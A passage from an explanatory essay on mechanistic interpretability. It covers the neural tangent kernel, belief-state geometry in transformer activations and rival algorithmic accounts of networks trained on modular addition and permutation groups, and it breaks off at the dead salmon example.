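The neural tangent kernel raises the same issue about training itself. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved that under certain conditions a very wide network trains as if it were a much simpler, linear model. Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for input x when its weights are θ, and let θ₀ be its weights before training. If the weights change only a little, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

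The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) records how much the output would respond to a small change in each weight. It is a complicated function of x, but it stays fixed during training, so learning amounts to linear regression with ∇f(x; θ₀) as the input. The only thing that matters about two inputs x and x′ is the dot product of their gradients,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀),

which is the neural tangent kernel. From it, theorists can calculate what the network will learn and often how well it will do on new data.

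All this depends on the weights changing very little. For example, suppose a linear network has n hidden units. Unit i multiplies the input by b_i and then by a_i, and the network sums the results and divides by √n. Every a_i starts at 1, half of the b_i start at 1 and the other half at −1, so the output starts at 0. If we train the network in very small steps until it outputs 1 for the input 1, each weight changes by about 5 per cent with 100 units and by about 0.5 per cent with 10,000. Many tiny changes add up to a large change in the output, and the approximation improves as the network gets wider.

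If the network divides by n instead of √n, each weight has to change by between 36 and 55 per cent, however many units there are, so the linear approximation no longer holds. Simon and colleagues describe the same contrast in real architectures. Under what researchers call lazy scaling, which corresponds to dividing by √n, a network's internal activations hardly change in training, whereas under rich scaling, which corresponds to dividing by n, the network learns features, meaning that its hidden units come to respond to useful patterns in the data.

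The difference also appears in networks of ordinary size. In an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues reproduced, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the error fell although the weights barely moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. The kernel describes the first case well, but it doesn't capture how the weights gathered in the second.

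It also tends to overestimate how much data networks need. For some tasks in which the answer depends on only a few directions in the input, networks that learn features provably need fewer examples than any kernel method.

A proof that relies on idealised assumptions can still explain a real system if the details it leaves out make little difference to the behaviour in question. Physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles, and it works well for the air in a tyre. The minimal models that philosophers discuss explain real systems in the same way. For a trained network, someone has to test whether the omitted details matter, by measuring how far the weights move during training or checking whether restoring softmax changes the result.

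The answer can differ between two stages of the same model's training. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models are nearly linear in their weights during fine-tuning. The neural tangent kernel may therefore explain much about how a pretrained model adapts to a new task, even if it explains little about how the model learned its features.

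## Does a matching geometry inside a model show that the model uses it?

The Bayesian account of in-context learning predicts a network's outputs without reference to its activations. Other researchers look in the activations for the probabilities that an ideal predictor would assign. They calculate these probabilities for each possible input, plot them as points, and check whether the activations form the same shape. The formal object is then a geometric figure that they can draw before training the network.

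### Beliefs about a hidden state

The figure comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that produces symbols while moving between states that an observer can't see. In a two-state example, the process emits a 1 or a 0 at each step, and the probability of a 1 is 0.8 in the first state and 0.3 in the second. The process then stays in its state with probability 0.9 or switches with probability 0.1.

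An observer who knows these numbers can keep track of how probable the first state is. If the observer starts at 0.5 and sees a 1, Bayes' rule gives

(0.5 × 0.8)/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73.

The process may now switch states, so the probability that it is in the first state becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.27 = 0.68. The observer uses this figure when the next symbol arrives.

The same rule works for any number of states. Let η be the list of probabilities, one for each state, which researchers call a belief state. Let T(x) be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. After x is observed, η becomes ηT(x) divided by the sum of its entries, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

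In the example, the belief in the first state after two symbols is 0.18, 0.40, 0.51 or 0.78, depending on which symbols came and their order. Longer sequences give more values, all between 0.13 and 0.85, because there is always a chance that the process has just switched states. The reachable beliefs lie on a line when there are two states, and in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state when there are three. Every new symbol squeezes and shifts the whole set of points, and repeating this can produce a fractal, a figure whose parts resemble the whole.

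### A fractal in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such a fractal in a small transformer. They trained it on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and has its own token, which it emits with probability 0.85. The transformer had four layers and activation vectors of 64 numbers. They trained it only to predict the next token in sequences of up to ten, and the training data did not include the hidden states.

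The researchers then ran every possible sequence through the network and calculated the ideal belief b for each. They used linear regression to find a single map from the activation vector a to the belief,

b ≈ Wa + c.

When they plotted the map's output for the last layer, the points formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

The map has only 195 adjustable numbers, so it could hardly have produced the fractal by itself, and several controls confirmed this. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers kept the fractal but assigned its points to the wrong sequences, the regression placed everything in the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

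Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though. Its transition probabilities imply that the probability of A coming next is always 0.11 plus 0.66 times the belief in A's state, and likewise for B and C. The outputs of any accurate predictor therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal, regardless of how the predictor computes them.

Shai and colleagues also used a process without this property. It produces two random bits, then the XOR of those bits, and repeats. An ideal predictor of this process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The network represented these states separately. Distances between the ideal beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the distances between the points read from the activations, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31 per cent. This time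 the researchers found the geometry only by combining the activations of all the layers.

A network doesn't need this geometry to do the task. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Finding the linear geometry in trained networks is therefore a discovery about what training produces. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly test whether their networks use the geometry to update beliefs.

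### What the last few tokens already contain

Someone might be able to read the beliefs from a network's activations even if the network hadn't learned to represent them. We can see how this could happen in the two-state process by comparing the ideal belief with the formula 0.17 + 0.25x₁ + 0.35x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two symbols seen so far.

| Symbols seen | Ideal belief in the first state | Formula |
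|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1, 0 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0, 1 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1, 1 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The formula is just a weighted sum of symbols, yet it is never off by more than 0.02. If a network only stores its last two inputs in its activations, a regression can find the formula and recover the beliefs almost exactly. Even untrained transformers, such as the untrained Pythia models, store their recent inputs.

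In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) checked for this with small transformers trained on processes with four hidden states and six symbols. The states changed in the same way in every condition, but the symbols revealed them to different degrees. For example, the first state emitted its most common symbol 78 per cent of the time in the easy condition and 24 per cent in the hard one. All the trained networks predicted nearly as well as an ideal observer.

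A linear map recovered the beliefs with an R² (the share of variance accounted for) of 0.925 in the easy condition, 0.849 in the medium and 0.777 in the hard. These figures are less impressive when compared with the controls. The table gives the errors as KL divergences, which measure how far one set of probabilities is from another and are 0 when the two are identical.

| Condition | Beliefs, trained | Beliefs, untrained | Beliefs, last four tokens | Transitions, trained | Transitions, untrained |
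|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 | 0.114 | 0.120 |
| Medium | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 | 0.221 | 0.271 |
| Hard | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 | 0.360 | 0.350 |

For beliefs, the trained networks had no reliable advantage over untrained ones, and a map that used only the last four tokens did at least as well as either.

The columns for transitions come from a different test. X sorted the activations into four clusters, matched each cluster to a hidden state, and compared how often the network moved between clusters with the true probabilities of moving between states. Training made a clear difference only in the medium condition. In the easy condition, the symbols reveal the state so clearly that an untrained network does almost as well. In the hard condition, the clusters were no better than randomly assigned states.

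These results mean that, without a suitable control, a high R² is weak evidence of learning. They don't refute Shai and colleagues, whose fractal became clearer with training.

The control may also have to be more specific than an untrained network. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary-looking text while nudging its activations in one of eight directions at every token. The active direction changed from time to time, but only to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model on the text and used a regression to read its beliefs about the active direction, with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the eight directions followed one another in any order, scored 0.41 on the same documents. Most of what the regression read therefore didn't depend on the model having learned the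 ring.

Jerpelea also found that the average activations for the eight directions formed a ring, but showed that this could be an artefact. Just after a change, the activations may still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always next to the current one, and this would pull the averages for neighbouring directions together. In text from before the first change, the obvious ring disappeared but a fainter one remained. The true order of the directions fitted best out of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight points on a ring, whereas in the control models it fitted no better than a typical order.

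### Readable but unused

A network may not use a representation it has learned, so X also intervened on the networks in two ways. One was to replace a network's activation vector with one from another sequence. In the easy condition, the output changed far more when the replacement came from a different cluster (KL divergence 0.236) than when it came from the same cluster (0.009). The difference between the two divergences was about 0.07 in the medium condition and 0.002 in the hard condition.

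The other was to replace the vector with a cluster's average and compare the output with the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state. In the easy condition, the correct average reduced the error from 0.785 to 0.323, while a wrong one raised it to 0.938. The medium condition showed a similar pattern. In the hard condition, the error was 0.0223 with the correct average and 0.0228 with a wrong one, so the choice of state made almost no difference.

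Both interventions replace the whole vector, including whatever else it contains. If the vector comes from after the second of the two layers, as its label suggests, it also completely determines the output. In that case, the swaps show that the clusters group activations that lead to similar predictions, but not that the network uses the clusters to compute anything.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) made a more targeted change to Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network. They fitted an ordinary regression to estimate the beliefs from the network's activations, then made the smallest change to the activations that would move the regression's output to a new belief. If the network used the part of the activations that the regression relied on, its predictions should have changed to match the new belief. They hardly changed, although the regression estimated the beliefs almost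 perfectly.

The reason lies in how regression chooses its weights. Along each of the main directions in which activations vary, the weight is

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to 0. Suppose the activations vary a lot along one direction, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, and very little along another, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. The weights are then 0.5 and 10. To raise the reading by 1, the smallest change moves the activations by 0.1 along the quiet direction and by only 0.005 along the other. If the network ignores the quiet direction, almost nothing happens.

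If we set λ/n to 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01, and the same procedure moves the activations mostly along the first direction. In the Mess3 network, Emneby and colleagues found that penalising the regression made it read the beliefs about 40 times less accurately, but reduced the prediction error after an intervention from 0.214 to 0.002. That is almost as low as with distributed alignment search, which trains directly on the results of interventions. Testing the regression on new sequences wouldn't have exposed the problem, because the ordinary regression still read the beliefs much more accurately than the penalised one.

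So this network does contain beliefs in a form that affects its output, but not along the directions that an ordinary regression finds. However, Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the output, and in Mess3 each belief corresponds to exactly one next-token prediction, so changing the belief there is hard to distinguish from changing the prediction. The XOR process would make a better test, since many of its beliefs lead to the same prediction.

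Language models that learn about a process only from their prompt can also have readable beliefs in layers where they do not seem to use them. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave Qwen-3-1.7B long sequences from hidden Markov models and found a noisy version of the fractal. When the states changed slowly and the symbols were unreliable, they could read the beliefs in the first three layers. But replacing the entire activation vector in those layers did not move the prediction towards what the new belief implied, while replacing it in later layers did. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the beliefs were readable but no replacement moved the prediction in this way. That model was also worse at predicting the sequences, so it may have made little use of beliefs.

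Dai and colleagues also intervened on simpler quantities. Of the rival algorithms they compared, a weighted combination of the last few symbols, much like the formula in the two-state example, provided the quantities with the most consistent effect on Qwen's predictions. They conclude that language models approximate the ideal predictor using a limited window of recent symbols and don't carry out the full update step by step. If so, an ideal belief state can closely match a model's activations even though the model follows a different algorithm.

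### Looking for beliefs in ordinary text

Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so there are no ideal beliefs to compare with a model's activations. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore searched for the shapes directly in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. A sparse autoencoder had already split the activations of one layer into 16,384 features, only a few of which are active at once. Levinson grouped features with similar directions in activation space and found 13 candidate groups whose combined activity appeared to fill a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent.

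A group of features can fill a triangle simply because each one covers its own region. In that case, the best single feature would predict the next token as well as the position in the triangle does. If the triangle represents a mixture of possibilities, the position should predict it better. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed this test on at least one of two samples, one from near the corners and one from the interior. None of three randomly assembled groups passed.

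Levinson then pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. Only one candidate both passed the predictive test and could be steered. Its corners seem to stand for the first, second and third person ("I", "you" and "they"), and its steering score of 0.419 was the highest.

The evidence for calling this a belief is still weak. One of the random groups scored 0.358 for steering. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text. The candidate passed the predictive test only near the corners, and in the interior the position predicted worse than the best single feature. The interior is where a model would be unsure which person the text is in, and representing that uncertainty would distinguish a belief from a simple label. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary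 and doesn't claim to have shown that the model tracks beliefs.

### Steering along a curve

Experiments that compare two routes between the same points give better evidence that a shape matters. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution well. As the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

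Suppose we want to change the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500. The usual method is to move the activations halfway along a straight line towards those for 700. When Sarfati and colleagues did this, the predictions centred on 500 but were much too spread out. When they moved the activations along the curve instead, the spread stayed much closer to what it should be. We could not have found this difference using only a map from the activations to the mean.

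Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, extended the comparison to several other tasks. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and found that the average activations for the seven answers formed a loop. If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 22 per cent of the radius from the centre, and not near any day. Steering along the straight line made the model's answer jump from Monday to Thursday, while steering along the loop took it through Tuesday and Wednesday. Over four tasks, involving days, months, letters and ages, straight lines took the outputs about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as the curved paths did.

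It is unsurprising that the model answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" along the loop, because the researchers drew the loop through the average activations for those days. Their reverse test is more informative. They started with a smooth sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the loop. For days of the week, the resulting path matched the loop with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, at 0.47 compared with 0.24. The search covered only 32 dimensions of the space in which the researchers had fitted the loop, which may have improved the match.

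Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that fitting shapes to natural activations could also help exclude the degenerate maps used to prove that any algorithm can match almost any network. This seems reasonable, since that proof relies on activations that no input produces. But in all their experiments, the represented quantity is the answer itself. They leave steering intermediate quantities to future work, and most claims about a model's algorithm concern those quantities.

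A matching shape by itself therefore supports only the claim that a simple map can recover the ideal beliefs from the activations. Successful interventions support the causal claim that the model's output depends on the part of its activations that represents the belief. Neither explains how the network arrives at the belief. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues studied this question in simple settings in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They found that transformers form intermediate fractals related to the ideal one but different from it. They traced the process that produces these fractals and connected it to a form of belief updating constrained by the transformer's architecture. This mechanism, unlike the ideal shape, explains why the intermediate fractals differ from the ideal.

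## What if several correspondences fit the same network?

An ideal belief state could match a language model's activations even though the model seemed to use a simpler algorithm. The same problem arises in small networks trained on group operations, such as adding hours on a clock or combining shuffles of a pack of cards. Several teams claimed to have worked out how these networks compute their answers, but they described different algorithms.

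### Adding on a clock

Addition modulo 12 works like a clock numbered 0 to 11, so 7 + 9 = 4. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it learned to add the others correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed improvement called grokking.

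Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network adds by rotating around a circle. It places each number a at the angle wa, where w is 360 degrees divided by the modulus, or a multiple of that. It then combines the two inputs using standard identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, it gives every possible answer c the score

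cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For 7 + 9 modulo 12, w is 30 degrees and the inputs are at 210 and 270 degrees. The identities give a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which belong to 120 degrees, the angle of 4. The answer 4 scores 1, but 3 and 5 each score 0.87. Adding the scores from several values of w, called frequencies, helps distinguish 4 from these close competitors.

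| Distance from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with w = 30° | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| Score with w = 150° | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The network that adds modulo 113 used five of the 56 available frequencies. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in its outputs. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance, and when they removed all the others, it did slightly better than before. They also tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the rotation circuit formed gradually while the network still seemed only to be memorising. The sudden improvement came later, as the network discarded what it had memorised.

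### Clocks and pizzas

To use these identities, a network has to multiply numbers that depend on a by numbers that depend on b. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described an algorithm that avoids this. They called it the pizza and the algorithm with multiplication the clock.

In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle. The average of 7 and 9 points towards 8, while the average of 1 and 3 points towards 2, in the opposite direction. Both pairs add up to 4, so the network has to treat opposite directions as equivalent. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU units. The drawback is that the average of two distant points lies near the centre of the circle and gives only a weak signal. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, write the resulting score as

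|cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so the first factor for 1 + 7 is 0 when w is 30 degrees. Every answer then gets the same score, and the network has to rely on other frequencies. The clock algorithm's scores don't depend on a−b, so researchers can tell the two algorithms apart by comparing near and distant pairs. Zhong and colleagues reported finding the pizza algorithm in transformers with constant attention and the clock algorithm in transformers that learn where to attend. If they were right, a small change in design can lead networks to learn different algorithms from the same data.

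Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute this. They studied all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency as one group. Before ReLU, each of these neurons computes roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′), where φ and φ′ are fixed for that neuron. If φ and φ′ are equal, this is the same as

cos φ (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ (sin wa + sin wb).

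The neuron then depends only on the sum of the two points, as in the pizza algorithm. Across hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that φ and φ′ were nearly equal in both supposed clocks and pizzas. They also examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. In one of its groups of neurons, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points filled a disc, as in a pizza. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

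If this is right, the trigonometric formula describes the network's output well, but the network computes that output differently from the clock algorithm. Barez and colleagues still present the trigonometric identities as the algorithm these networks learn. There is also a small but statistically significant difference between the two kinds of network in how closely φ and φ′ agree.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all follow one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. To add 7 and 9 modulo 12, we can add their remainders after division by 3, which gives 1 + 0 = 1. Adding their remainders after division by 4 gives 3 + 1 = 4, which leaves a remainder of 0. The answer is 4,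 the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 4.

The numbers that share a remainder form a coset. If a neuron's frequency shares a factor with the modulus, the neuron responds identically to every number in a coset. A neuron with any other frequency responds to what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are close together at that frequency. Each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and several frequencies together leave only one.

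McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies a network learns would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their experiments confirmed this for networks that are deep or learn their own input vectors. But they derived the prediction by adding up cosine scores at random frequencies, so its success supports the trigonometric account just as well as the remainder account. Better evidence for the remainder account is that networks trained to add modulo 66 tended to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66. Even so, an algorithm abstract enough to cover both the clock and the pizza doesn't identify which of them a network uses.

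### Shuffling five cards

Clock arithmetic is an example of a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining them. One element must change nothing, and every element must have an element that undoes it. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, called S5, in which combining two elements means doing one shuffle after the other. Unlike in addition, the order can change the result.

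Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the trigonometric account to all finite groups. They used representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On their account, the network turns the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), and multiplies them to get ρ(ab). It then gives each possible answer c the score

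tr(ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)) = tr ρ(abc⁻¹).

Here c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c, and tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c = ab. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the trigonometric account is a special case.

Chughtai and colleagues predicted that a network's outputs would be sums of such traces for a few irreducible representations, which can't be broken down into smaller ones. In their main S5 network, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the outputs. One records only whether a shuffle is even or odd, and the other, the standard representation, uses four-by-four matrices. They also reported that they could extract the product matrices from the network's activations, and that removing the parts their account identified harmed performance.

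In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task and found no evidence that it multiplies matrices, except in the trivial even-or-odd case. Instead, they found that nearly every neuron responds identically to all the shuffles in a coset, such as the set of all shuffles that move the bottom card to the same place.

One of their neurons in effect checks whether two shuffles together take the bottom card to the top. The first shuffle moves the bottom card to position j, and the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 as j goes from 1 to 5. The second shuffle moves the card at position i to the top, and the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 as i goes from 1 to 5. The two numbers cancel exactly when i equals j, which is when the bottom card ends up on top. Otherwise the total is positive or negative, and ReLU discards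 the negative totals, so the network needs other neurons to detect those cases. With enough such checks, it can identify the combined shuffle.

Stander and colleagues tested this with interventions on 128 networks. If the networks rely on cancellation, reversing the signs of both numbers should not affect the answer, but reversing only one should make it wrong. Accuracy was 100 per cent when both signs were reversed and 0 when only one was. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the information that ReLU discards, reduced the average loss from about 2 millionths to less than a trillionth. They argued that the matrix account doesn't predict this improvement.

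The network's outputs couldn't settle the dispute because the two accounts predict much the same outputs. For the standard representation, the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2. A network that counts the cosets ab and c share is counting the same cards. Stander and colleagues proved a more general link of this kind and used it to explain why the outputs had seemed to support the matrix account.

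### How the accounts fit together

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. The matrix account didn't explain what the ReLU units do, and the coset account didn't determine what values the neurons should take. Many different sets of values cancel in the right cases, but some of them would leave the network unable to recognise the other cases.

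Wu and colleagues found that the representation's matrices rearrange a small set of vectors. For the standard representation of S5, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and a shuffle rearranges them just as it rearranges the cards. Each neuron uses two of these vectors, b and b′, and another vector a that is the same for the whole circuit. For the inputs x and y, it computes

ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′)

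and contributes this amount times −bᵀρ(z)b′ to the score of each answer z. Because a shuffle can turn b only into one of the five vectors, the first term takes at most five values, one for each coset. This is why Stander and colleagues saw so few distinct responses. Each neuron also uses only one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's response to one input has this form exactly when it has both properties.

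The combined account also explains why networks learn one irreducible representation of S5 much less often than the standard one, although both use four-by-four matrices. The rarer representation's smallest set of vectors has 10 members instead of five, so a complete circuit needs a neuron for each of 100 pairs instead of 25.

To check their account, Wu and colleagues used it to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks without testing every input. For 45 of them, they proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent in about a third of the time it takes to run every input. The average minimum across all 100 was 50.4 per cent, because the method proved nothing useful for about half of them. In many of those, they found that the vector a varied between neurons or that some pairs were missing. The coset account gave a minimum of 0 for every network.

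These results favour the combined account, but a minimum of 0 doesn't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned the coset account into a proof. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account can't explain and got similar results, so those interventions are weaker evidence for it than they seemed. About half of the networks still lack a full explanation, although all of them have the two properties that the earlier teams described.

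Later theory supports part of the matrix account for every finite group. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that training almost always drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, and that each neuron ends up using only a rank-one part of the representation's matrices. The rank-one result fits the formula that Wu and colleagues found. The proof assumes that the network trains on every pair of elements and squares its inputs instead of applying ReLU. It doesn't imply that neurons respond to cosets. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses representations to calculate, before training, which part of the input space a network has to find. This calculation lets researchers derive falsifiable predictions about the delay in grokking.

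### Counting every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* how many explanations would pass the usual tests if researchers could check all of them. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched it for explanations in two ways.

One search started with the network's parts, listing every sub-network and keeping the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. It then looked for ways to interpret every unit in each sub-network as a logic gate, by dividing the unit's values into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. An interpretation was valid if each gate followed correctly from the ones before it. On average, each sub-network had about 536 valid interpretations, for a total of more than 45,000.

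In the other search, Méloux and colleagues started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that could stand for the algorithms' gates. They found 159 matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent, some for each algorithm. The matches required only a choice of units and a way to divide up their values, not an elaborate alignment map.

Larger networks had more competing explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with parts, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, which makes sense because a network that computes more gates has fewer idle parts. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the search could cover only the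 last few layers, where it found 3,209 working sub-networks.

The 159 matches are more worrying than the interpretations of sub-networks, because they passed interventions, while the interpretations had to pass only observational tests, which are weak. But XOR has only four inputs, so there are only 16 ways to choose a base and a source, ignoring the small amount of noise the researchers added to the inputs. A network for S5 has 14,400 possible inputs, so a false match has many more chances to fail.

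Some of the 159 may be compatible. Suppose a network computes whether at least one input is 1, then passes the result unchanged through the next layer. Swapping the value in either layer has the same effect, so the gate can be correctly assigned to either one. Méloux and colleagues count these as incompatible explanations, but a researcher could accept both. It is harder to accept two different algorithms for the same computation.

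### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026) respond to this result in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* by comparing whole families of networks. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them test whether two networks share an interpretation without first identifying it.

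To compare networks A and B, researchers make variants of each by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a variant of A has activations more like those of another variant of A than like those of a variant of B, allowing for linear transformations. If A and B work in the same way, this should happen only about half the time. They repeat the comparison starting from B and turn the results into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means the two sets of variants are indistinguishable on this test.

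Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. They built 100 networks for each program. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name-prediction task that Sutter and colleagues used. Earlier studies had found different circuits for this task in the two families. The average score was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

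The method could reduce the work of interpretability, since researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one that works in the same way. But they must already know which parts of each model matter for the task, and knowing this is a large part of explaining the model. A high score also doesn't show which of two rival accounts of a network is correct. The method could show that networks thought to use the "clock" and "pizza" algorithms work alike, but researchers would still have to look inside them to find out how they work.

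### Are the accounts really rivals?

Whether two interpretations are equivalent also depends on how much detail they include. Sun and Toneva point out that an interpretation that includes every weight is shared only by identical networks, while one that includes only inputs and outputs is shared by every network with the same behaviour. Rival accounts may therefore describe one computation at different levels of detail. This is true of much of the work on groups, where the trigonometric account turned out to be a special case of the matrix account, and cosets and representations two properties of the same neurons. Differences in detail do less to explain the rival accounts of the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues compared only explanations with the same purpose and kind of simplification.

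Further interventions may separate the rival accounts, but only if they target something the accounts disagree on. The swaps in the pairs network did, whereas many of the interventions on S5 networks would have had much the same results on either account. One could instead choose the simplest explanation, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation, and simplicity didn't single one out in their experiments.

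They also consider accepting several explanations at once, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics. The two versions describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. For practical purposes, any explanation that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough.

This is reasonable when people have different questions. Someone who wants to know which wrong answers an S5 network will rank highly can use either the trace or the number of shared cosets. Someone who wants to know why it prefers one representation to another of the same size needs the pairs of vectors. But the clock and the pizza conflict on whether the first layer of neurons receives the sum of two points or an angle the network has already added up. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could answer this question by measuring what those neurons receive.

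## How is a correspondence tested against what the model does?

Researchers could choose between the clock and the pizza by measuring something on which the two accounts disagree. More often they have a single proposed match and need to know how far to trust it. Interchange interventions are the usual check, but almost any network can pass them if the alignment map is flexible enough. Four other tests catch some false matches: repeating the analysis on random networks, scrambling everything the match treats as irrelevant, predicting behaviour on new kinds of input, and turning the match into a proof about the network's accuracy.

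### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict what the photographs showed. A scan measures so many places at once that a few will fit any pattern by chance, and the analysis didn't correct for this.

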